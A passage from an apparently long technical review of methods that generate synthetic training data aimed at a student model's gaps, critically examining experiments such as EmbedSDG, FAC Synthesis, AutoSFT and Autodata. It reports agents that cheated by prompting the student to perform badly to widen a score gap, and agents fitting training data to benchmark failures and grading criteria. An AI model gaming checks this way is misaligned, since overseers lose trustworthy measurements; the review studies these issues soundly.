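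The method first turns each training example into a list of numbers, using a weighted sum of the student's representations of the tokens. It then uses a standard technique such as principal component analysis to compress each list from thousands of entries to two or three, which gives each example a position on a map. Next, it slides a rectangular window across the map and counts the examples inside. For Granite 3, an IBM model, most windows contained 30 to 50 examples. About 1,000 contained fewer than ten, and the method treats these as sparse regions.

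Next, the program picks two examples from opposite sides of a sparse region and averages their token representations. It feeds the average to the student with an instruction to copy the input, and the student outputs a rough draft in words. A larger teacher, Mistral Large, then uses the draft and the two examples to write a complete problem that combines elements of both examples.

If the two examples have positions e₁ and e₂ and the compression is linear, their average has the position (e₁ + e₂)/2. The midpoint of two points in a rectangle lies inside it, so the average falls in the sparse region. The experiments used t-SNE, which is nonlinear, so the average may fall outside that region. The teacher's problem can also end up elsewhere on the map, because the teacher works from text, not the position.

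The case for targeting sparse regions is based on a correlation. The researchers divided a three-dimensional map into regions and found that the student tended to be more accurate in regions with more training examples (Pearson correlation 0.813, Spearman 0.806). This doesn't prove that adding examples raises accuracy, because unusual problems may be both rarer and harder.

To test the method, the researchers trained three student models on 500, 1,000 or 4,500 new mathematics problems. The control used seeds drawn at random from the same source, MetaMathQA, a collection of about 400,000 problems. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after training on 500 and 4,500 problems.

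| Test | Student | Base model | Random, 500 | EmbedSDG, 500 | Random, 4,500 | EmbedSDG, 4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Granite 3 8B Code | 55.0 | 76.1 | 78.2 | 77.3 | 79.0 |
| GSM8K | Granite 3.1 8B | 74.0 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 35.4 | 35.4 | 62.0 | 72.3 | 74.6 |
| MATH | Granite 3 8B Code | 18.0 | 22.5 | 24.9 | 24.0 | 28.2 |
| MATH | Granite 3.1 8B | 20.0 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 35.7 | 36.1 |
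| MATH | Mistral 7B | 11.0 | 21.4 | 24.4 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

EmbedSDG outperformed the control in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception was Granite 3.1 on MATH with 1,000 problems, where it scored 32.1% and the control scored 35.7%. With 4,500 problems, its advantage ranged from 0.4 to 4.2 points. The largest advantage, 26.6 points for Mistral 7B with 500 problems, looks doubtful because the control's score is identical to the base model's. Either training on 500 random problems had no effect or the table contains a mistake.

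The comparison also changes both the location of the seeds and the teacher's task. In the control, the teacher received one problem and wrote a similar one, while EmbedSDG's teacher received two problems and a draft and had to combine them. Combining problems may produce better training data wherever the seeds come from. A control that combined two random seeds would show how much the sparse regions contribute.

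EmbedSDG skips windows that contain no examples, since most of them lie outside the area the data occupies. It can therefore add examples to sparse areas but can't discover a missing one. If no bill in the dataset changes an earlier sum, no pair of seeds will reliably lead the teacher to write a bill that does.

### Targeting features that no sample activates

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, look for gaps in the student's internal representations. As a model processes text, it represents each token by a list of numbers called activations, 4,096 of them at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites such a list x as a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then reconstructs x from it:

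z = ReLU(xW)

x̂ = zWᵀ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes large activations in z, so the network learns to describe each token with few entries. Each entry, called a feature, ideally responds to one recognizable pattern. The version in this study has 65,536 features and keeps only the 20 strongest for each token.

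To find out what a feature responds to, the researchers collected the ten passages that activated it most. GPT-4o mini summarized what the passages had in common and judged whether the feature was relevant to the task. For detecting toxic messages, a feature that responded to questions about robbery counted as relevant, while one that responded to the word "According" did not. Two people checked samples of the features GPT-4o mini had selected for three of the tasks, and they both confirmed 84% to 86% as relevant.

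The measure of coverage compares the generated data with an anchor set, a reference collection that represents the target task:

FAC = |F(generated)| / |F(anchor)|

F is the set of relevant features that at least one sample activates, and FAC stands for feature activation coverage. If bills in an anchor set activate 50 relevant features and the training data activates 35 of them, coverage is 0.7 and the other 15 become targets. Unlike EmbedSDG, this method can find something completely missing from the training data, as long as the anchor set contains it and the autoencoder has a feature for it.

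The theoretical argument for filling these gaps is an upper bound on the difference between a model's error on the target task and its error on the generated training data:

difference ≤ 2C · TV(target, generated) + sampling error

C is the largest possible loss on a sample. TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The bound explains why missing cases matter, but it is too loose to predict results. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.5 gives a bound of 1, which any model satisfies. Matching features also doesn't guarantee a small distance, because very different texts can activate the same features.

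FAC Synthesis, the generation method, handles the missing features one at a time. The teacher writes a few candidates from the feature's description, and the autoencoder measures how strongly each activates the feature. The program puts a strong and a weak example into a second prompt to illustrate the difference, then keeps the new samples that activate the feature most. For toxicity detection, the samples activated 81.8% of the missing features, compared with 69.6% when the prompt contained only the description. These figures count even the faintest activation. With a stricter threshold of 2.0, the share fell to 40.7%.

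Li and colleagues report that coverage correlated with performance across datasets made by different methods, at 0.95 for toxicity detection, 0.85 for reward modeling (where a model learns which of two answers people prefer) and 0.72 for following instructions. These correlations rest on few observations, since each point is a whole dataset. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers targeted 30%, 60%, 90% or all of the missing features. Toxicity detection improved with each step even when the total stayed at 200 samples, so the gain didn't come simply from more data.

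The paper's most prominent result concerns the amount of data, and the comparison is with *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which generated instructions without seeds or a target. The researchers gave an instruction-following model only the template text that normally precedes a user's message, and the model then wrote a message itself. Data generated this way may contain too few examples of a particular skill. *Magpie* warns of weaker results on reasoning tasks and attributes them to the small proportion of reasoning instructions.

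Llama-3-8B had a similar win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 with 2,000 samples from FAC Synthesis as with 300,000 from Magpie. The 300,000-sample result comes from the earlier paper, not from a new training run. Li and colleagues also trained on 2,000 Magpie samples, which gave a win rate of 6.0% after correcting for answer length. With the same number of samples, FAC Synthesis reached 20.3% and the best of the other methods reached 11.3%.

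The design of the experiment probably favoured FAC Synthesis. The guideline for selecting relevant features names AlpacaEval 2.0 and notes that it favours direct answers. The prompt for writing the training answers also called for headings and bullet points, while the researchers mostly ran the other methods with their original code. The result is still good evidence that a small, targeted dataset can be effective, but the ratio of 150 to 1 may not hold on a test that the researchers didn't have in mind.

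The toxicity detection experiment included a control that targeted random features instead of missing relevant ones. The score measures how well a model ranks toxic messages above harmless ones, and the baseline was 39.0%. With the same number of samples, targeting random features raised the score to 50.6%, while targeting missing relevant features raised it to 62.6%. The random features seem to have come from the full set, which includes many unrelated to toxicity, so the 12-point difference combines the benefit of choosing relevant features with that of choosing missing ones. Separating the two would require a control that targets features chosen at random from all the relevant ones, including those the data already covered.

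A third version replaced the features with clusters of ordinary embeddings and generated samples for the underrepresented clusters. It reached 45.6%, less than the random features did. This is some evidence against using an embedding map to find gaps, although EmbedSDG finds its regions differently and has only been tried on mathematics.

FAC Synthesis added little on reasoning tasks. Three student models gained between 0.3 and 1.5 points on GSM8K and between 0 and 1.5 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on patterns spread over several layers, while their autoencoder uses only one. For a skill such as working out which amount a bill replaces, a description in words may work better.

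### GoalCover's fine-tuning experiment

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested whether GoalCover's filtering and generation improve a model that summarizes financial reports. They trained Qwen-3-14B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that makes the better answers in a group more likely. Each summary had to contain three to five bullet points, cover the main economic indicators and policies, and state what they imply for investors. GPT-5 graded the summaries on factual grounding, completeness, specificity and structure. The overall score, out of 5, was a weighted sum of these grades.

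The original data was a random sample from GovReport, a collection of government reports. The filtered data contained only the samples with good alignment scores, and the teacher wrote the synthetic data from the subgoals and the judge's explanations. The test set was the same 256 reports in every case.

| Training data | Samples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 0 | 3.21 |
| Original | 9,216 | 3.77 |
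| Filtered | 4,375 | 4.12 |
| Synthetic | 2,209 | 4.02 |
| Synthetic and original | 11,425 | 3.92 |
| Synthetic and filtered | 6,584 | 4.20 |

The synthetic data did better than the original data with about a quarter as many samples. Because GRPO trains on the student's own answers, the benefit probably came from the synthetic inputs and not from any summaries the teacher wrote. The inputs may have helped because they addressed the diagnosed gaps. A simpler explanation is that many government reports in a random sample have little financial content, so any set of synthetic financial reports might have done better.

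The combination of synthetic and filtered data scored highest, so Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues conclude that the two complement each other. Their more detailed results don't support this. They also scored the models on ten "coverage subgoals", which are mostly kinds of report rather than separate skills. The table compares the filtered data with the combination.

| Kind of report | Test reports | Filtered | Synthetic and filtered | Change |
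|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative with few numbers | 113 | 4.227 | 4.227 | 0 |
| Charts or tables without explanation | 81 | 4.214 | 4.236 | +0.022 |
| Specific to one country | 78 | 4.214 | 4.170 | −0.044 |
| Very long | 121 | 4.216 | 4.216 | 0 |
| Mixed or conflicting signals | 124 | 4.219 | 4.219 | 0 |
| Central-bank policy | 9 | 4.267 | 4.139 | −0.128 |
| Government fiscal updates | 72 | 4.236 | 4.178 | −0.058 |
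| Economic outlooks | 20 | 4.213 | 4.162 | −0.051 |
| Single industry | 70 | 4.245 | 4.204 | −0.041 |
| Malformed or not a report | 27 | 4.206 | 4.159 | −0.047 |

Adding synthetic data lowered six of the ten scores, left three unchanged and raised one, yet the overall score rose from 4.12 to 4.20. Every score for the filtered data is above 4.20, so its overall score of 4.12 is hard to explain. Weighted by the number of reports, the ten scores average 4.22 for the filtered data and 4.21 with synthetic data added.

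The groups overlap, since their sizes add up to 715 and there are only 256 test reports. The overall score could therefore be lower than all ten group scores if the worst summaries were of reports that belong to few groups or none. But the combination shows almost no such discrepancy with the same grouping. Two separately trained models also have oddly identical scores, to three decimal places, on the three largest groups. One of the columns or the overall score of 4.12 may contain an error.

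Until someone resolves this, the gain of 0.08 is weak evidence that synthetic data improves on filtered data. Two other findings look more reliable. Filtering raised the score for every kind of report by 0.37 to 0.54 points over the original data, and adding synthetic data to the original raised every score by 0.13 to 0.21. So the synthetic data seems to help when the existing data is poor, but it may add nothing once a developer has filtered it well.

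All these results come from one student model and one judge, GPT-5. GPT-5 both supplied the reward during training and graded the test summaries, so some of the improvement may reflect its particular preferences. This affects every trained version, but a second judge could still rank them differently.

### Isolating the effect of conditioning

Unlike CRAFT's comparison, GoalCover's experiment has no control that uses synthetic data from an unconditioned prompt, so it is unclear how much of the 4.02 score comes from the diagnosis and how much from having more financial reports. A suitable control would use the same teacher to generate another 2,209 samples from a prompt that asks only for financial reports.

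The discriminator complicates this comparison. If it scores the control's candidates against the diagnosed subgoals, it will select for them and make the control partly goal-conditioned. If it uses a general standard for the control but not for the targeted data, the two sets will differ in both prompt and selection. Crossing the two factors would solve the problem:

| | Discriminator checks general quality | Discriminator also checks the subgoal |
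|---|---|---|
| Prompt names only the topic | No conditioning | Conditioning by selection |
| Prompt contains the subgoal and the gap | Conditioning by prompt | Both |

A further version could give the teacher the subgoal with an explanation taken from a different subgoal. If the student improved just as much, the content of the diagnosis would matter little, and the benefit would come from naming the subgoal or from longer and more varied prompts. GoalCover and CRAFT lack this control, but Li and colleagues ran a partial version for FAC Synthesis. When they replaced 20% of the feature descriptions with those of randomly chosen features, the toxicity detection score fell from 62.6% to 58.9%. This 3.7-point drop is smaller than the 4.4-point variation reported for the original score, so it is only weak evidence that the content of the descriptions matters.

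Each version should have the same number of accepted samples and several training runs, since a difference of 0.08 could easily arise by chance. The developer should then compare scores on the targeted subgoal with scores on the others. If conditioning works, the targeted subgoal should improve most. A similar rise in all of them would suggest that the student benefited only from more training in general.

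## Updating generation as the student learns

A diagnosis describes the student at one point in its training. Suppose a developer generates 10,000 samples about amended amounts, and the student learns the skill from the first 2,000. It learns little from most of the other 8,000, although each takes as much compute to generate. Kessler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers discarded much of a synthetic dataset with little or no loss in the student's performance.

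With GRPO, which learns nothing from a question when all the answers in the group get the same score, the waste is easy to calculate. If each answer is right with probability p and the group has eight answers, this happens with probability

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

If the student tries a question eight times independently, the chance that its answers are all right or all wrong is 0.8% when it gets the question right half the time, and 66% when it gets it right 95% of the time. A question it gets right 5% of the time is just as wasteful as one it gets right 95% of the time, but may become useful once the student improves.

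A developer can adapt the data to the student's progress by choosing new seeds after each round of training. Agents can take over more of the work by deciding in each round whether to write, repair or remove samples. The developer can also train the generator itself, rewarding it for samples that have the desired effect on the student.

### Choosing seeds by the student's uncertainty

Kessler and colleagues use a loop with five steps:

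1. The student answers the questions in a seed dataset.
2. A program scores the seeds and selects the 1,000 with the highest scores.
3. The teacher writes a new question based on each selected seed, then answers it.
4. The new samples join those from earlier rounds.
5. The student goes back to its original weights and trains on the whole collection.

Of the several methods compared for scoring the seeds, the student's loss on its own answer did best overall. This is the usual training loss with the student's answer in place of the correct one, so it measures how unsure the student was. The score is 0.05 if the student gives each token it writes a probability of 0.95, and 0.51 if it gives each token a probability of 0.6. The calculation needs no answer key or second model.

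The score misses confident mistakes. If the student reports the old figure in an amended bill with high confidence, the score is low and the teacher never receives that bill as a seed. The loss on the correct answer would catch such mistakes, but it worked less well in the experiments.

Each of the four tasks used a different student. The table shows the percent accuracy each student reached with seeds selected by its own uncertainty.

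| Task | Student | Samples | Student's accuracy | Teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Mistral-7B | 10,000 | 80.6 | 94.9 |
| MATH, three easiest levels | Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 56.1 | 91.8 |
| ProntoQA (logic) | Qwen1.5-7B | 8,000 | 96.9 | 98.9 |
| Game of 24 | Qwen2.5-7B | 6,000 | 85.0 | 22.6 |

In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. The student far outperformed its teacher because the teacher created the samples by working backwards from solutions, which is much easier than solving new puzzles. Starting from 13 × 8 − 10 × 8 = 24, for example, the teacher replaced 13 and the first 8 with unknowns and looked for other pairs with the same product, such as 4 and 26.

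Random selection needed 33% to 100% more data than the best method to reach the same accuracy. It ignores the student's state, so it is equivalent to generating a fixed dataset of the same size. Because each task had only one student, the results don't show whether the size of this gap depends on the task or the model.

Selecting questions by the student's uncertainty worked about as well as using more expensive scores, and often better. The LLM judge was fairly effective, but it requires the teacher to answer every question itself and then grade both answers. Kessler and colleagues conclude that a developer should spend the money this costs on more samples instead. A separate reward model did worse than random selection on Game of 24, partly because it gave higher scores to long answers. Two methods that selected varied seeds barely improved on random selection. Selecting questions the student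 had answered wrongly worked well on three tasks but did worse than random selection on GSM8K.

These comparisons count generated samples or teacher tokens but leave out the cost of training the student. With ten rounds of 1,000 samples, the student trains on 1,000 samples, then 2,000, and so on up to 10,000. This adds up to 55,000, or 5.5 times as many as a single run on the final dataset. The loop still saves money when the student is small and the teacher is expensive, but with a large student and a cheap teacher, it may be better to generate twice as much data and train once.

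### Why difficult seeds help

Selecting difficult seeds helps only if the teacher's new samples are difficult too. The teacher may simplify one hard problem and complicate another, so the student's loss on a seed only weakly predicts its loss on the sample the teacher writes from it. Over a whole batch, these changes largely cancel out, and Kessler and colleagues found a high rank correlation between the median loss of the selected seeds and that of the generated set.

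The correlation across rounds could arise simply because the student is improving, which would lower both medians. In a more convincing comparison, which kept the student fixed, accuracy was generally lower on samples generated from high-loss seeds than on samples generated from random seeds. This difference was least clear on ProntoQA.

A developer can therefore control the difficulty of a batch but not of a single sample. The method also depends on a teacher that can solve problems that are hard for the student. On three of the four tasks the teacher was right more than 90% of the time, and on Game of 24 a program checked its work.

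### Agents that revise the data

DataEnvGym (2025), which *AutoSFT* names among its closest predecessors, was an early attempt to automate the whole process. Its agent observes a student's errors and successes and generates training data in response. More recent systems use general coding agents, which can also search for data, write training scripts and run them.

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave such agents a small base model, a benchmark and ten hours on one GPU. The agents could use any training method, but all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. They then wrote new versions of their training scripts, up to ten for some tasks, changing the data, its format and the training settings. *AutoSFT* cites this as evidence that agents spend most of their effort on data, but Rank and colleagues also mention the tuning of training settings, which makes the evidence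 a little weaker.

The scores have risen quickly since March 2026, when the best agent averaged 23.2 across seven benchmarks. The base models averaged 7.5, and their developers' instruction-tuned versions averaged 51.1. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had reached 36.2 with GPT-5.6 Sol and the TrainExplorer system 39.0.

TrainExplorer addresses agents' tendency to stay with their first approach. It lists possible strategies from more than 300 papers and changes only one component of the pipeline at a time. The training objective or data source changed between consecutive training runs in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. When the researchers allowed several changes at once, the score for one base model fell from 37.8 to 34.2, probably because an agent that adds new samples and changes the learning rate together can't tell which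 of them helped.

A better tool for writing data can also improve the agents. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes ANDES, a tool that generates samples and returns a diagnostic report, which the agent uses to adjust the next batch. *TrainExplorer* lists a score of 33.4 for ANDES with the model GLM-4.7. Without the tool, Rank and colleagues recorded 7.5 for GLM-4.7, no better than the untrained base models. The two setups differ in other ways too, but the 26-point gain suggests that the tool made a large difference.

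### How AutoSFT divides the work

AutoSFT limits the agent to changing the data. Every round starts from the same base model, Qwen3-1.7B, and uses the same training script and token cap. The agent can adjust the proportions of categories, remove samples, repair them, replace their answers, write new samples and change the order.

The researchers first gave the whole job to a single agent running GPT-5.5, with the goal of raising the student's scores on IFEval and IFBench, two tests of whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The agent completed 32 rounds in 11.5 hours and adjusted only the proportions of categories in each one. Scores on both tests peaked in the ninth round. Training logs and other output filled the agent's context window, so the system compressed its history ten times.

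AutoSFT splits the job between several agents. An executor runs the training and testing in a separate session and returns short reports. Four analysis agents look at the training data, the student's failures, the training signals and the history of earlier rounds, and each proposes a change. A synthesis agent writes new samples, and a meta agent makes the final decision. Before each round, the meta agent must record what it expects and why. Afterwards it checks separately whether the score rose and whether the expected change appeared in the student's answers, since a higher score without that change must have another cause.

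Adding the analysis agents raised the best IFEval score from 62.4 in 50 rounds to 67.1 in 30. The paper attributes this to a wider range of changes, and the range was wider, since the run without analysis agents again only adjusted proportions. The paper also says that repairing samples and replacing answers made up 55% of the changes, but its own breakdown lists these only 17 times out of 165, or about 10%, compared with 58 times for removing samples.

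The analysis agents helped, for example, with instructions to repeat the request word for word before answering, which the student often failed to follow. An analysis agent found that 792 training samples for this skill used the same template. The meta agent added 2,752 samples with different wording and order, and the success rate rose from 39.0% to 73.8%. In the run without analysis agents, the agent added more samples with the old template, and the rate rose from 23.8% to 25.0%.

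### When new samples help and when they don't

The researchers tested the synthesis agent separately, with a much larger cap of 100 million tokens per round. The agent writes samples for a skill when the pool contains far fewer than 1,000 suitable ones. The skills it targeted in the ninth round had between 4 and 161 suitable samples. The best IFEval score was 81.58 with the agent and 78.15 without it. On IFBench, the scores were 51.95 with the agent and 49.02 without it.

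In round 15 of the single-agent experiment, the agent accidentally repeated the recipe of round 9, which gives an estimate of the noise. The scores were 1.5 points lower on IFEval and 2.5 points lower on IFBench. The IFBench gain of 2.9 points is hardly larger than that difference. The IFEval result is more secure because every round from the ninth onwards beat the best of the 31 rounds without synthesis. However, the search was run only once with the synthesis agent and once without, so repeating it could give a different gap.

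Most of the benefit came from a few skills. The score on repeat_prompt, the test category for the repetition skill described above, stayed near 40% for eight rounds. It rose to 75.6% in the round when the synthesis agent added a batch for that skill, then stayed between 62% and 80%. The other experiment reached about the same level by varying the wording, without generating new samples. The two experiments used different token caps and slightly different measures, but they suggest that the student mainly needed more variety, whether from new samples or from better use of existing ones.

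The synthesis agent also wrote batches for odd_even_syllables in three rounds, and the success rate was zero each time. *AutoSFT* concludes that more data can't teach a constraint the model is unable to follow. This may be right for such a small model, since it reads tokens, not syllables. But the score could hide progress. If every word of a 50-word answer must fit the pattern and the student gets each one right with probability 0.9, only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of its answers will pass. Before giving up on a skill, a developer should check for partial success and perhaps start with shorter answers.

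The researchers estimate that a 20-round run requires about $1,900 in model calls and 130 GPU-hours. Synthesis also slowed the loop. In a 64-hour programming experiment, the system completed 15 rounds without the synthesis agent and six with it. The best scores were similar, at 64.8% and 65.8%.

### Steering by the test that supplies the score

AutoSFT's scores come from the same benchmarks that guide its search. The agents read the student's failures on IFEval, sort them into the benchmark's categories, and write samples for the categories where the student is weak. A program removes samples that share long runs of words with the test questions. This prevents copying, but the data can still match the test's categories far more closely than it matches what users ask for. The paper's ethics statement mentions results on held-out benchmarks, but the paper reports results only for benchmarks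 that guided the search.

Rank and colleagues treat some forms of this practice as contamination. In one of their cases, Claude Opus 4.6 went through the student's failures on a function-calling test sample by sample and generated training data to target them. In another, Kimi K2.5 read the grading criteria of a medical benchmark and wrote data to match them. Goal-conditioned generation does much the same by design. It becomes a problem when the same questions are used for both the diagnosis and the final score, because the score no longer measures whether the student can handle new cases.

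Choosing the best of many rounds adds a smaller bias. If 30 recipes are equally good and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about two points above the true average. This inflates the scores of runs both with and without synthesis, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

The remedy is to divide the test material into three parts. For the bill summarizer, the developer could use one set of bills to find the student's weaknesses, another to choose among the rounds, and a third for a single final test. The third set should preferably come from a different source, as in the tests of CRAFT.

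### Writing questions of the right difficulty

*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the difficulty of each question before adding it to the dataset. A language model called the challenger writes a question from a document, along with a rubric for grading the answers. The student and a much larger model each answer the question several times, and a judge scores the answers. If the question is unsuitable, the main agent tells the challenger why and asks for another.

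For questions about computer science papers, the student was Qwen3.5-4B and the larger model had 397 billion parameters. The system accepted a question only if the student averaged below 0.5, the larger model averaged at least 0.65, and the gap was at least 0.2. A high score from the larger model helps show that the question has a good answer. Ordinary prompting seldom produced questions that met these criteria. On the questions it did produce, the student averaged 0.68 and the larger model 0.70. An accepted question took 6.6 attempts on average, and 80% of the failed attempts produced questions that were too easy.

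Legal questions, by contrast, were too hard. With ordinary prompting, the student averaged only 0.16 and often scored zero on every attempt, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. The researchers used a judge, rather than fixed limits, to decide whether each question was suitable for training. The student's average rose to 0.28, and its scores varied more across attempts at the same question.

The researchers trained the student with GRPO on equal numbers of questions from ordinary prompting and from the loop. They also ran the experiment on mathematics and physics problems. The table shows average scores between 0 and 1.

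| Test | Before training | Ordinary prompting | Autodata loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, ordinary questions | 0.630 | 0.727 | 0.774 |
| Computer science, questions from the loop | 0.366 | 0.500 | 0.632 |
| PRBench law | 0.280 | 0.377 | 0.441 |
| PRBench law, hard questions | 0.167 | 0.253 | 0.315 |
| Principia (mathematics and physics) | 0.504 | 0.511 | 0.515 |

In law, the 4-billion-parameter student outscored the 397-billion-parameter model, which reached 0.404 on PRBench without further training. GPT-5 graded these answers, and Kimi-K2.6, which supplied the training reward, ranked the models in the same order, so the result does not depend on one grader.

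The computer science experiment isolates the effect of the loop better than the law experiment, because both sets of questions passed the same quality check. In law, the judge screened only the loop's questions, so part of the gain may come from removing bad questions. The judge also had statistics on how models score on PRBench, so the benchmark had some influence on the training data. In all three fields, the loop used far more computation per question. A fairer control would generate five or six ordinary questions from each document and keep the best.

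The gain on Principia was only about one point, and better reasoning may not explain all of it. On a related set of problems, Kulikov and colleagues looked at answers that changed from wrong to right after training on the loop's data. In 55% of these cases, the original student had run out of tokens before finishing, while the trained student finished within the limit.

Autodata fits the questions to the student as it was before training. After training, the student averaged 0.632 on new questions of the kind the loop produces, so many of them would now be too easy to meet the loop's limit of 0.5 on the student's score. To keep improving the student, the developer would have to run the loop again with the trained student in place of the original. The experiments stop after one round, so they don't show how long the gains would continue.

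### Improving the agent that writes the data

Kulikov and colleagues also optimized the data-writing agent by rewriting its prompts while leaving its weights unchanged. In each iteration, one language model analyzed the agent's failed attempts for common causes, and another edited the prompts. The system kept the new prompts only if the agent did better with them on a separate set of papers. After 233 iterations, the share of questions that separated the student from the larger model rose from 62.1% to 79.6%.

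Some of the changes would be useful in other pipelines. Under the new prompts, the challenger had to keep the paper's solution out of the background text and reject any question a model could answer without the paper. The new prompts also removed rubric criteria that subtract points, because these had often wrongly lowered the larger model's score.

The "even larger performance uplift" reported in the abstract is an increase in the share of accepted questions. The researchers didn't train a student on the improved agent's data. Generating more questions that separate two models doesn't necessarily produce better training data, especially since Kulikov and colleagues found that some questions depended too heavily on particular experimental numbers. The rule that questions must require the paper could make this problem worse.

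The agents also sometimes cheated by changing the student's prompt to tell it to perform badly, which widened the gap between the two models' scores without improving the question. The researchers then restricted what the agents could change. Any system that rewards such a gap needs a similar restriction, because lowering the weaker model's score is easier than writing a good question.

### Training the generator on examples of the target

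Prompts can specify only what a developer or an agent can put into words. *SoftSRV* (DeSalvo, Kagy and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a sample of the kind of text wanted and steers a generator towards it by minimizing a loss, without changing the generator's weights. On coding, mathematics and reasoning, students trained on the resulting data did better than students trained on data from hand-written prompt templates.

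*Generating Synthetic Datasets for Few-shot Prompt Tuning* (2024) describes a way to steer a model without changing its weights. The method trains a soft prompt, a short sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) placed before the model's input in place of words. Training adjusts the vectors until the model assigns a high probability to a few real examples. The model then uses the soft prompt to generate many similar examples.

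This approach can capture features that are hard to describe, such as the typical structure of an appropriations bill. But it rewards the generator for producing samples that resemble the examples, regardless of their effect on the student. The generator will therefore keep producing such bills even after the student can summarize them. The developer also needs real examples of the missing case, which may be scarce.

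### Rewarding samples for their effect on the student

Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, train a generator directly on what its data does to a student. Their method, developed at Stanford, is called Dataset Policy Gradient. Its objective is to maximize

E[Φ(A(D))], with D drawn from the generator

where D is a generated dataset, A(D) is the student after training on it, and Φ is a number that measures how well the student meets the goal. The measure must be differentiable, meaning that calculus can give the effect on Φ of a tiny change in the student's weights. A loss on reference answers qualifies, but a program that only returns pass or fail does not.

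If a student is trained on a generated dataset and the resulting Φ is used as the generator's reward, the whole dataset receives a single number. When 50,000 samples raise Φ slightly, that number doesn't show which of them helped and which did harm. Separating their effects would take a great many complete training runs, and Thrush and colleagues estimate that this could require thousands of times as much compute as ordinary reinforcement learning.

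Their solution is to give each sample xᵢ a weight wᵢ in the student's training loss:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ · ℓ(xᵢ)

All the weights equal 1, so training proceeds as usual. Afterwards, the method works backwards through the training steps to calculate how Φ would have changed if one sample had counted slightly more. This derivative becomes the sample's reward:

rᵢ = ∂Φ/∂wᵢ, at w = 1

For example, suppose the student has only one weight, θ, which starts at 0, and Φ = −(θ − 1)², which is highest at θ = 1. The loss has a slope of −2 on sample A and +1 on sample B, so one training step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ to 0.1. Counting A more heavily in that step would have moved θ closer to 1, so A's reward is 0.36. Counting B more heavily would have pulled θ back, so its reward is −0.18. A single training run therefore provides a reward for every sample, and GRPO uses these rewards to make the generator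 more likely to write samples like A.

Thrush and colleagues prove that these rewards lead to nearly the same updates as the compute-intensive approach if the student trains with large batches and small steps. The proof assumes stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm. In the experiments, the method failed with that algorithm and worked only with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, so the evidence for the working version is experimental.

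### A QR code in the student's weights

One experiment tested how precisely generated data can control a student by trying to make a 21-by-21 square of weights in GPT-2's output layer form a QR code, a target that no one could describe in a prompt. Each weight's increase or decrease gave a light or dark pixel. The generator, Llama 3.2, paraphrased Wikipedia articles, and GPT-2 trained on the paraphrases. After 200 updates to the generator, the code was scannable.

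Each update required 98,304 paraphrases and 96 training steps for GPT-2, for a total of nearly 20 million paraphrases. Because the experiment was so large, the researchers ran it only once and didn't test the generator on new articles. They did use new articles for a smaller picture, a 42-pixel image of the number 67. Only the version that worked backwards through all 96 steps with Adam got every pixel right, and it needed a second attempt. The paraphrases still looked like ordinary Wikipedia text, so reading them would not have revealed their effect on the weights.

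Other experiments had targets closer to a real capability. With Llama 3.2 as the student, the researchers set Φ to reward low loss on text in German, Spanish, French or Italian. The prompt asked for paraphrases of English articles and didn't mention translation, but the generator learned to write in the target language each time. Several simpler rewards, including similarity to the target text, did not reliably produce this result.

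In principle, a developer could apply this to the bill summarizer by defining Φ as the loss on only the dollar figures in a set of correct summaries, instead of the ordinary training loss. The generator would then learn to write the samples that best teach the student to get the figures right, even if nobody had worked out why the student gets them wrong.

The method is still far from practical at that scale. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, and with Llama 3.2 the researchers could work backwards through only one training step. They also didn't compare the method with a teacher that receives a written description of the gap. Asking for German text would have solved the language task with almost no extra computation, so a prompt remains the more efficient choice when a developer can describe the gap.

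## Judging the quality of synthetic data

The surest way to judge a synthetic dataset is to train the student on it and test the result. Chen and Zhong (2025), in *SynQuE*, define quality in these terms: one dataset is better than another if a model trained on it does better on real test data. The best of K candidate datasets is then

D* = argmaxₖ M(f(θₖ), E)

where f(θₖ) is the model after training on dataset k, E is a labelled set of real test cases and M is a measure of performance such as accuracy.

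This standard is hard to apply. A developer who wants to compare 30 versions of a dataset needs at least 30 training runs, and more if results vary between runs. Labelled real data may not exist, which is often why the developer turned to synthetic data. The result is also a single number for the whole dataset, so it doesn't show which samples to remove. Developers therefore use quicker measures, such as checking each sample with a program or measuring how varied the set is. One measure that Chen and Zhong tested scored 32 datasets in 19 seconds, once an embedding model had converted the samples into lists of numbers. These measures are useful only if they predict how the trained student will perform.

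### Rules, execution and agreement

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2026), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models*, generated sentences that had to combine given words, such as "bicycle", "ride" and "street", into a plausible everyday scene. A program removed every sentence that lacked any of the given words. This check would accept "The street rides a bicycle", so they also had a language model score each sentence for grammar and common sense.

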